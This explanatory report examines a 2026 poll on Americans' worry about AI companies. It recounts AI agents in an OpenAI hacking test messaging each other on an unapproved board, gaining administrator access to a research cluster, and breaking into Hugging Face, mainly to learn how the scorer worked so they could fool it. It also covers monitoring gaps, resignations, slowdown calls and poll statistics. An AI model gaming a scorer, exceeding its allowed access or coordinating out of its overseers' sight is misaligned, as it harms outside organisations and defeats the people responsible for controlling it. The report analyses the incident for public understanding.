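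Two outlets also reported rising worry in their headlines. *International Business Times* wrote that Americans "are growing more worried", and bdnews24 wrote that "AI anxiety" had reached a "new high". Reuters published no earlier figure for worry about AI companies, so the 73% cannot show an increase. The only increase in its article was in the share who saw AI's effect as negative, which rose from 36% to 39%, and that question was about AI's impact, not anxiety. The "new high" was the highest figure since March, when Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question.

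## What people had heard: OpenAI's agents leave a test and break into another company

Two months before the poll, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Lange described the incident as background to the public's worry and noted that neither company knew about it at first. No published question covered whether respondents had heard of the incident, so its influence on their answers is unknown.

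### What happened and who knew

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measures how well AI models can hack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards its public products have. The agents left the test and broke into another company, Hugging Face, in an attack that peaked between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an intrusion, which the company had detected earlier that week. The agents had gained access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but the company found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It had reported the incident to law enforcement but did not yet know whose agents they were or which model ran them. The story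 was in the national news by 20 July, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

OpenAI read about the attack without realizing that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later a security alert pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison explains how OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found in its investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so.

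OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". By the company's later account, the internal alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face peaked, although the statement could be read to mean that OpenAI caught that attack.

Lange said that neither company knew at first. Hugging Face missed the intrusion for a few days at most, then stopped it, while OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the main attack to learn that its agents were the attackers.

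On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted that brief update with Hugging Face's 23-page report. OpenAI staff gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI published its main findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a 37-page technical report.

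| Event | Date | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| Agents begin exchanging messages without permission during training | May | 5 August |
| An OpenAI team notices the messages and unintended internet access | Late May | 26 August |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, without OpenAI's name |
| OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | 17 July | 26 August |
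| Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | 5 August |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 20 July | 21 July |

The late-May warning is the most damaging entry for OpenAI. The company declared a security incident on 5 July after the agents caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests, and the attack followed within days.

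### What METR found

OpenAI asked two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's findings. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face. They were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

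An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August, accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

The evidence on why the agents attacked comes mainly from the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible, and within hours the agents had found a way to produce the data without solving the tasks. They then reasoned that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

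OpenAI's first explanation, in July, was different. It wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and Hugging Face also described the intrusion as an attempt to get answers. OpenAI's August findings partly reconcile the two accounts. Agents reached outside services while searching for solutions, and concern about the scorer kept many of them going after they had the answers. Greenblatt also lists the search for particular solutions among the less common reasons for joining. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check that the agents expected, so the attack could not have improved their results.

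On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found little sign that they wanted to harm Hugging Face or deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others declined to join because it was outside their task.

METR's investigation had limits that matter when someone cites it as independent. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stated that the removals, except where noted, did not matter to its conclusions. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Because there was so much material, the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable". METR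 also acknowledged that it made some drafting decisions partly because it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

### What respondents could have known in September

Everything in the table was public at least three weeks before Ipsos began interviewing on 17 September. National outlets had also covered METR's figures. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* put the number of agents in its headline, but described the attack as lasting six days. The six days appear to be counted from the start of the message board on 8 July, since California's later complaint says the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days.

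Respondents could also have known that California was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relayed the news from POLITICO on 6 September. Bonta, the state's attorney general, had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier under a binding agreement that included security commitments.

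California sued OpenAI on 16 November, eight weeks after the poll. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and it called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations.

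The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

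An EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic also became public after the poll. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had sent both companies requests for information but had not opened a formal investigation. Anthropic had said that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

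On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. There is a dispute over whether the EU's AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

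These later events can't explain answers given in September. They also don't show that the respondents were right, since the lawsuit consists of allegations and the Commission has made no finding.

### From one incident to "companies are not doing enough"

A person who concludes from this incident that AI companies are not doing enough to prevent serious harm is relying on four premises:

1. OpenAI lost control of its agents.
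2. Reasonable precautions would have prevented the attack or stopped it sooner.
3. A similar failure could seriously harm society.
4. Other AI companies have similar weaknesses.

The loss of control is well established. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR agree that the agents attacked an outside company, and OpenAI wrote that no human had directed them to.

OpenAI's findings also support the premise about precautions. The company already used software to check the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of misbehavior, but did not use it on these tests. It also conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

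OpenAI wrote that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This refers to the system in use in August, which OpenAI had improved with knowledge of the incident. The July version might have done worse, so the claim is weaker evidence than it looks.

The premise about serious harm requires more extrapolation, because the known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Forlini pointed out that equally capable agents could break into a bank or a hospital.

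In OpenAI's defense, the tests ran without the normal safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise computer systems more than 100-fold. That is good evidence about products, but it is less reassuring about internal testing, where companies deliberately remove safeguards and run unreleased models.

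There is also some support for generalizing from OpenAI to AI companies as a whole. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all major AI companies, besides Anthropic's three breaches. But those incidents vary in severity, and their number does not show how good each company's precautions are. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that OpenAI had not done enough by July 2026, but weaker evidence about its competitors.

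The 73% did not need to accept all four premises as proven, because a person can reasonably worry about a harm that is only plausible. Some may also have been thinking of dangers unrelated to this incident.

### The reply that OpenAI was open about it

OpenAI's defenders can reply that it disclosed the incident and let outsiders examine it. It named itself within a day of linking its agents to the break-in, and it published unflattering details. It gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and invited them back twice when they needed more data. An expert named Torr told Scientific American that some companies might not have been as forthcoming as OpenAI and Hugging Face.

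This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI hid the attack, but a weaker one to the poll's question, which was about preventing harm. Disclosure helps prevent harm only if it leads OpenAI or other companies to change their practices. The outside investigation cannot settle whether OpenAI's practices are adequate either, because its terms excluded how well the company's safeguards work and how the company plans to fix them.

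OpenAI's disclosure was not entirely its own choice. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, called in forensic specialists and notified law enforcement, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its role secret for long. EU officials later judged the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and wanted more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed Euronews' reporting.

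The changes OpenAI announced in August are a better defense than the disclosure. It paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended monitoring to tests like the ones in July. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. These steps address known failures, and OpenAI took them even though they slow its research. But in mid-September the public had little evidence beyond the company's word that they would work.

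The defenders' argument is stronger as an objection to using the incident to rank companies. Outsiders mostly learn about accidents in internal tests from the companies themselves, so a company that reports its failures can look more dangerous than one that doesn't. If the public punishes companies for reporting failures, they have a reason to disclose less, and later polls would then measure worry among people who know less about the risks.

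## Resignations, warnings and companies' calls for a slowdown

Ipsos began interviewing on 17 September, during an unusually intense spell of news coverage of AI risk. The attack on Hugging Face was two months old by then, but on 8 September a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Four days later, the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development. On 15 September, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that public attention to AI risk had surged. The center campaigns on that risk, but the huge audience for the resignation supports its account.

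### The resignation

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, was 27 and was leaving the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model absorbs vast amounts of data, so his job was to build models rather than to make them safe. He announced his departure on X on Tuesday 8 September, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) and an Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026), though some other accounts give the day before or the day after.

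Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving superintelligence would be AI that exceeds human intelligence and can build more capable versions of itself.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the researcher criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

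Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, and he objected to private companies deciding by themselves whether to build such a technology. Stanciuc pointed out that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake.

Coxon added in an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought Anthropic's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and could help justify pushing ahead.

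Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. According to MPR News, it had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown four days after the resignation, though not necessarily in direct response to it.

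Two senior Anthropic employees replied, and both agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, and Samuel Marks leads its Cognitive Oversight team. Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

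### Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%

Hubinger wrote on X, in reply to Coxon, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave his own estimate of the chance as more than 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

The estimate covers the death of all humans, which is much narrower than the "serious harm to society" in the poll. It extends to about 2036, whereas Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or about 2030. Hubinger gave only a minimum and offered it as a personal opinion. The post did not include a calculation for the number, so other people cannot check how he reached it.

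Lange reported the figure accurately, but put it under the subheading "AI researchers quit over fears". Only one of the two researchers he described had quit; the other, Hubinger, still worked at Anthropic.

For comparison, Nolan cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. The typical answer to a question about humans losing control of advanced AI was 10%.

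Nolan called that 10% close to Hubinger's figure, but Hubinger's is more alarming because it covers only extinction within a decade. The survey included outcomes short of extinction, and its questions, as Nolan described them, had no ten-year limit. Both differences should make the survey's figure higher.

The survey's two answers are also hard to reconcile, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and so cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The typical researcher's estimate evidently depends a good deal on how the question is worded, as the public's answers do. The survey is four years old, and many of its respondents would not have worked on the most advanced models.

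Some people reject such estimates. President Trump thinks the feared events "won't happen", which amounts to a probability near zero. Amodei accepts that the risks are serious but objects to treating them as a fixed chance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that good choices could make it very small.

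His view is compatible with Hubinger's, because a forecast of more than 10% already includes a guess about what developers and governments will do. Neither view gives the public a reliable estimate. Hubinger's post shows that the head of alignment research at a leading company considers extinction a realistic possibility and does not think the company has a solution.

### What a resignation can prove

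Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, because it cost him money. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. Nolan reported that the company was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing more to gain from "juicing up" that valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a public warning about the company was unlikely to raise their price.

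The press linked his departure to several others. Mills wrote that other researchers, particularly at Google, had also resigned over safety, but that they had worked there for years and presumably owned their shares by then. In a longer version of the Associated Press report, Huamani (2026) wrote that there had been high-profile resignations tied to safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic in recent years. None of these accounts named the people or gave their number, so they do not show whether such departures became more common in 2026. Nolan observed that OpenAI had drawn most of the earlier criticism, which is partly why a resignation from Anthropic drew so much attention.

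Someone who resigns sincerely can still be wrong, and a resignation adds little to the technical arguments about whether AI will cause extinction. It also does not prove misconduct, especially when the person leaving reports having seen no compromise on safety. Coxon knew Anthropic from only four months of working there.

Resignations are also a poor guide to what most employees think, because alarmed employees are more likely to leave and explain why than contented ones. A letter published in July is better evidence of how widespread the concern was. More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed it, including senior researchers at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. According to Nolan, they wanted tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories chose to sign, so they were not a representative sample either, but most had not resigned to make the point.

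### What the companies called for

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown. Most of that news came from one day, Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists four statements made within nine hours.

| Leader | Company | Statement (US Eastern time) | Commitment announced |
|---|---|---|---|
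| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 10 a.m.: an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI | About 11 a.m.: "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 12:30 p.m.: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Give outside evaluators access; no stock market listing in 2026 |
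| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | 7 p.m.: the essay's direction is correct, but the details "need working through" | None |

Major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but only Anthropic published a detailed proposal that day, and Musk's endorsement was three words long.

In early June, Anthropic had already called for developers to slow or suspend development, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which drew on AFP and Reuters reports. In late July, Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote, in a statement quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

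Amodei gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models increasingly help build their successors. He argues that this process, if left unchecked, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

His second reason is the Hugging Face attack. He concedes that it did minimal damage, but worries that if companies do not improve their safeguards, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The agents would use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

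Amodei also explains why he did not support the slowdown that others proposed in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have dangerous behavior to study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

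His plan has three steps, and each depends on different people:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access to its work so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
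3. The US and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, with some way to verify that each side complies.

Anthropic's only unconditional promise was about oversight, while the limits on speed depended on other companies and on governments. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, also asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to pass a national law that would require tests of leading models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked.

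The proposed slowdown is milder than the word may suggest. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress "will still seem fast". Some respondents may have had something more drastic in mind, both among the 55% who called a slowdown a good thing and among the 13% who called it bad.

Amodei, Altman and Pachocki had all just told the public, in effect, that existing precautions were insufficient for what was coming. Respondents who agreed with them would have had good reason to worry, so the 73% who worried about companies' precautions could include people the companies had persuaded as well as people who distrusted them.

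### Whether any company slowed down by itself

OpenAI has the clearest claim to have slowed down before the poll. Besides the pauses in training that followed the Hugging Face attack, it announced in August that it would slow development of a model called Astra because of cybersecurity concerns.

But these measures were short-lived or partial. OpenAI had released Astra to the public by 9 September. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training another model, significantly more powerful than Astra. Training began two weeks before Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Delaying one model while training another is not contradictory, but it makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI's overall pace fell.

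Altman's decision not to list OpenAI on the stock market in 2026 is weaker evidence. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But a listing is a way to raise money, and delaying it does not necessarily delay any model. Nolan had also reported three days earlier that the planned listing had already slipped towards 2027.

Anthropic paused some work after its models broke into outside systems during tests. Nolan said the pause covered training, while the Associated Press mentioned only some evaluations. Berkowitz noted that the company had wavered on whether slowing down alone was worthwhile.

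The usual argument against slowing down alone is that a company that does so gives up its influence without making the world safer. Coxon heard this argument at Anthropic and rejected it. The difficulty is real, but it also lets every company favor a slowdown in principle while waiting for the others. A reader who remembers only that AI companies called for a slowdown may wrongly assume that one was under way when Ipsos conducted the poll.

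### Trump, China and the case for speed

The day after Amodei's essay, reporters asked Trump at his golf course in Ireland whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. He answered that the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things he said would not happen. He did not rule out safeguards, saying "we could put guardrails".

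Technology figures who support fast development, including David Sacks, a former Trump official, warned that a slowdown would let adversaries less concerned about safety catch up. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in the UnHerd magazine article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

The argument against an American slowdown is that Chinese developers would not slow down just because American ones did, and that the country with the best AI would gain a large economic and military advantage. If a Chinese company reached the most dangerous capabilities first, the argument goes, Americans would have given up their lead without making AI any safer.

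Berkowitz reported no similar movement for a slowdown in China, which supports the first part. The second part is plausible, and Amodei accepts it. He warns in his essay that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". He and Trump therefore agree that falling behind China would be dangerous, but disagree about whether the US can safely use some of its lead to slow down, and whether the danger from AI itself is serious enough to justify doing so.

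If US companies are six months ahead of Chinese developers, they could delay a dangerous capability by up to six months without letting those developers reach it first. That would be between a quarter and half of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

To gain the rest, the US would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. Anthropic asks for both, through the ban on chip sales and the proposed international agreement. If neither works, Trump's objection is strong against a long slowdown but much weaker against a short one. The calculation also assumes Chinese developers would keep the same pace whatever American companies did. If they learn a lot from American models, a US slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

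Supporters of fast development also point to what people would lose by waiting. Amodei makes this case almost as strongly as they do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth, and notes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a one-year delay would mean another year of deaths that AI could have prevented. A delay would also slow other scientific progress, such as in mathematics, where one of OpenAI's models had just made a breakthrough.

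The economy is a more immediate concern. Lange wrote that heavy investment in data centers, which house the computers that run AI, was boosting growth. If companies expected slower progress, they might build fewer data centers, and construction firms and their workers would lose work.

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued for speed on the grounds that safety and capability go together. More powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, so building them could itself reduce accidents. Nolan added that when a more powerful model does depart from those intentions, the consequences can be worse. A model that fails half as often but causes ten times the damage each time it fails would be five times as harmful overall.

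Amodei responds to concerns about delay by arguing that a serious accident would be worse than waiting a year or two. Whether he is right depends on the probability of disaster, and people who accept Hubinger's figure will reach a different conclusion from people who accept Trump's.

### The charge of self-interest

Some critics thought the companies were calling for a slowdown out of self-interest. Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic and stop open source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Sacks suspected either "another bid for regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage, or a maneuver ahead of the midterm elections.

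Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar concern from the opposite political direction, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing a stock market listing. Unlike Sacks, he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He doubted that the industry should police itself, as did many of the poll's respondents.

A slowdown could help the companies that called for it in several ways. Limits on progress could preserve the existing ranking of companies, with Anthropic near the top. Large companies can afford evaluators and compulsory tests more easily than small ones. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might also be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Musk had a separate interest because Anthropic was a major customer of his data centers.

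Amodei's essay partly supports the critics. He writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He wants to keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones, but the same arrangement would protect today's leaders from new competitors.

The companies reply that they have made real sacrifices. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long advocated regulation despite accusations of hype and regulatory capture. In his November essay he adds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it has begun working with embedded evaluators. A slowdown is also an odd choice for a company trying only to maximize its value just before selling shares, since investors usually pay for growth.

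Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post count against the claim that the warnings are merely marketing. Coxon gave up his shares, and Hubinger embarrassed his employer by admitting that it had no plan. But employees can be sincere while executives see a commercial opportunity, and an executive can be motivated by both sincere concern and commercial interest.

The companies' motives do not determine whether a slowdown is a good idea. A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, as makers of safer cars do when governments raise safety standards. Self-interest matters more for deciding who should write the rules and how far to trust a company's account of its own conduct.

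Some critics who share Amodei's fears doubt his conduct more than his motives. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, argued that Anthropic was in practice racing to build the most capable AI it thought it could control, and planned to use its lead for alignment research only after that. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

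On the night the leaders made their statements, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. When Ipsos began its interviews five days later, both companies had promised to let outsiders check their safety work, but neither had announced a lasting limit on how fast it would improve its models.

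## Testing whether opinion had worsened

By the time Ipsos began interviewing, Americans had heard two months of alarming news about AI. Lange reported one sign that opinion had worsened. The share of respondents who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the question was first asked in March. None of the other AI results in the article came with an earlier figure, so a test of whether opinion changed starts with this question and then turns to what other pollsters found when they repeated theirs.

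### The series since March

Ipsos (2026) first asked the question in a poll of 20 to 22 March. It repeated the question every month until at least July, with the same wording and answer options, and always right after a question about people's own finances. The table gives every result up to September. The figures for March to July come from Ipsos' toplines, and the last two come from Lange. A dash marks an answer that Lange did not report.

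| Interview dates, 2026 | People interviewed | Negative (total) | Very negative | Mixed | Positive (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–22 March | 1,272 | 36% | 18% | 54% | 9% |
| 24–27 April | 1,269 | 34% | 16% | 55% | 10% |
| 15–18 May | 1,271 | 35% | 19% | 54% | 10% |
| 18–22 June | 1,262 | 34% | 19% | 53% | 11% |
| 24–26 July | 1,248 | 34% | 19% | 53% | 11% |
| 21–24 August | 1,215 | 36% | – | – | – |
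| 17–20 September | 1,277 | 39% | – | – | 11% |

The dates and sample size for August are inferred, because Ipsos completed two polls for Reuters that month and Lange did not say which one he meant. The later poll is much more likely to be the source, because it is titled "Reuters/Ipsos August Core Political" and the question had appeared in the core political survey every month since March. The other was a poll of 4,505 adults that ended on 3 August. Ipsos' release on it describes questions about the cost of living and political ideology but none about AI.

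Ipsos also updated its party identification weight over the summer. Until July it matched the sample to a 2025 survey, adjusted for changes since then. By the poll that ended on 3 August it had switched to the survey's 2026 edition. The switch could hardly have produced the September rise, because the party weights have so little effect on the results for this question.

### Whether the September rise could be chance

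It is tempting to compare the 3-point rise with the poll's 3-point margin of error and call the result a near miss. But August's poll had a sampling error too, so the margin for the change is larger than the margin for either poll alone. The standard error of a difference between two polls is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents. For August and September this is √(0.36 × 0.64/1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) = 0.0194, or 1.9 points. Ipsos' usual design effect of 1.06 raises it to 2.0 points, which gives a margin of 1.96 × 2.0 = 3.9 points. The 95% interval for the change therefore runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7.

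If opinion had not moved, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about 13% of the time. Rounding adds some doubt, because the unrounded rise could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points, and only the very top of that range would exceed the margin. Even if Lange's August figure came from the larger poll, the interval for the rise would run from roughly zero to 6 points.

Opinion may still have worsened. If the negative share really rose by 3 points, two polls of this size would show a change larger than the margin only about a third of the time. Each poll would need about 2,100 respondents for an observed 3-point change to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

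Comparing September with March instead of August gives the same result, since the negative share was 36% in both earlier months. March also had the lowest positive share of the series. Between March and September the negative share rose by 3 points and the positive share by 2, so the negative lead grew by only one point, from 27 to 28. If these changes were real, some people had moved from the mixed group to the negative one and others to the positive one.

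Measured from July, the rise is 5 points, which is larger than the margin. But seven readings make 21 possible pairs, and someone free to choose among them would find a difference larger than the margin nearly half the time even if opinion never changed. The party figures show how a single pair can mislead. In March, Democrats were 3 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's effect negative. The gap was 13 points in April, according to Ipsos, and 5 points in May. Someone comparing only March with April could have reported that AI was rapidly dividing the parties, though most of that increase had disappeared by May.

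"The highest share since March" is weak evidence that opinion had worsened, because the series has only seven readings. If opinion had not changed and the figures varied only by chance, each reading would be equally likely to be the highest, so September would have a one-in-seven (14%) chance of setting a record. A record in a series of 50 readings would be much stronger evidence.

A better test compares September with all the earlier readings combined. The six polls from March to August covered 7,537 people, and on average 34.8% gave a negative answer. September's figure was 4.2 points higher, and the margin of error for that difference is 3.0 points because the earlier sample is large. Chance alone would produce a gap that size about 0.6% of the time.

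That percentage overstates the evidence, because September was singled out as the highest of seven readings, and one of the seven has to be the furthest from the others. Multiplying the probability by seven, a rough correction, gives about 4%. With the larger design effect of 1.68 that Annenberg reported for its survey, the corrected figure would be about 20%.

Opinion was probably a little more negative in September than in the preceding months. The share had not been rising steadily before then, going from 36% in March to 34% in July and back to 36% in August. Later readings of the same question are the best check. They should fall back towards 35% if the September result was partly a fluke, but several readings near 39% would be strong evidence of a real change.

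### What other repeated questions found

AP-NORC asked the same question in 2025 and 2026 and found a much clearer decline. In *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 52% expected AI to do more to hurt than help society, up from 44% in 2025, while the share who expected it to do more to help fell from 22% to 14%. The remaining share was 34% in both years, so the net shift was from "help" to "hurt".

AP-NORC interviewed 1,036 adults for its 2026 survey between 29 July and 10 August, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. If the 2025 survey was about as precise, the margin of error for the change between the two surveys is √(4.1² + 4.1²) = 5.8 points. The 8-point rise is larger than that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

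The Quinnipiac University Poll found a larger change. In March 2026, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year before. With 1,000 respondents in each poll and a high design effect of 1.7, the margin of error for such a change would be just under 6 points. Rutgers University surveys also found that anger about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Anger differs from a judgment about AI's effects, but both moved in the same direction.

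Gallup (2026) reached a similar conclusion from its annual survey with Bentley University, which found that Americans became less favorable towards AI in 2026. Young adults changed most, becoming more skeptical about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. In one small exception, the share who thought AI was better than people at helping students with homework rose from 26% to 29%. Attitudes had improved over the previous two years, so the 2026 decline was a change of direction.

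The evidence from within 2026 is more mixed. In a survey the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) conducted between 17 February and 20 March, 42% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the US over the next decade, and 17% expected a positive one. When the center repeated the question between 16 June and 19 July, 39% expected a negative impact.

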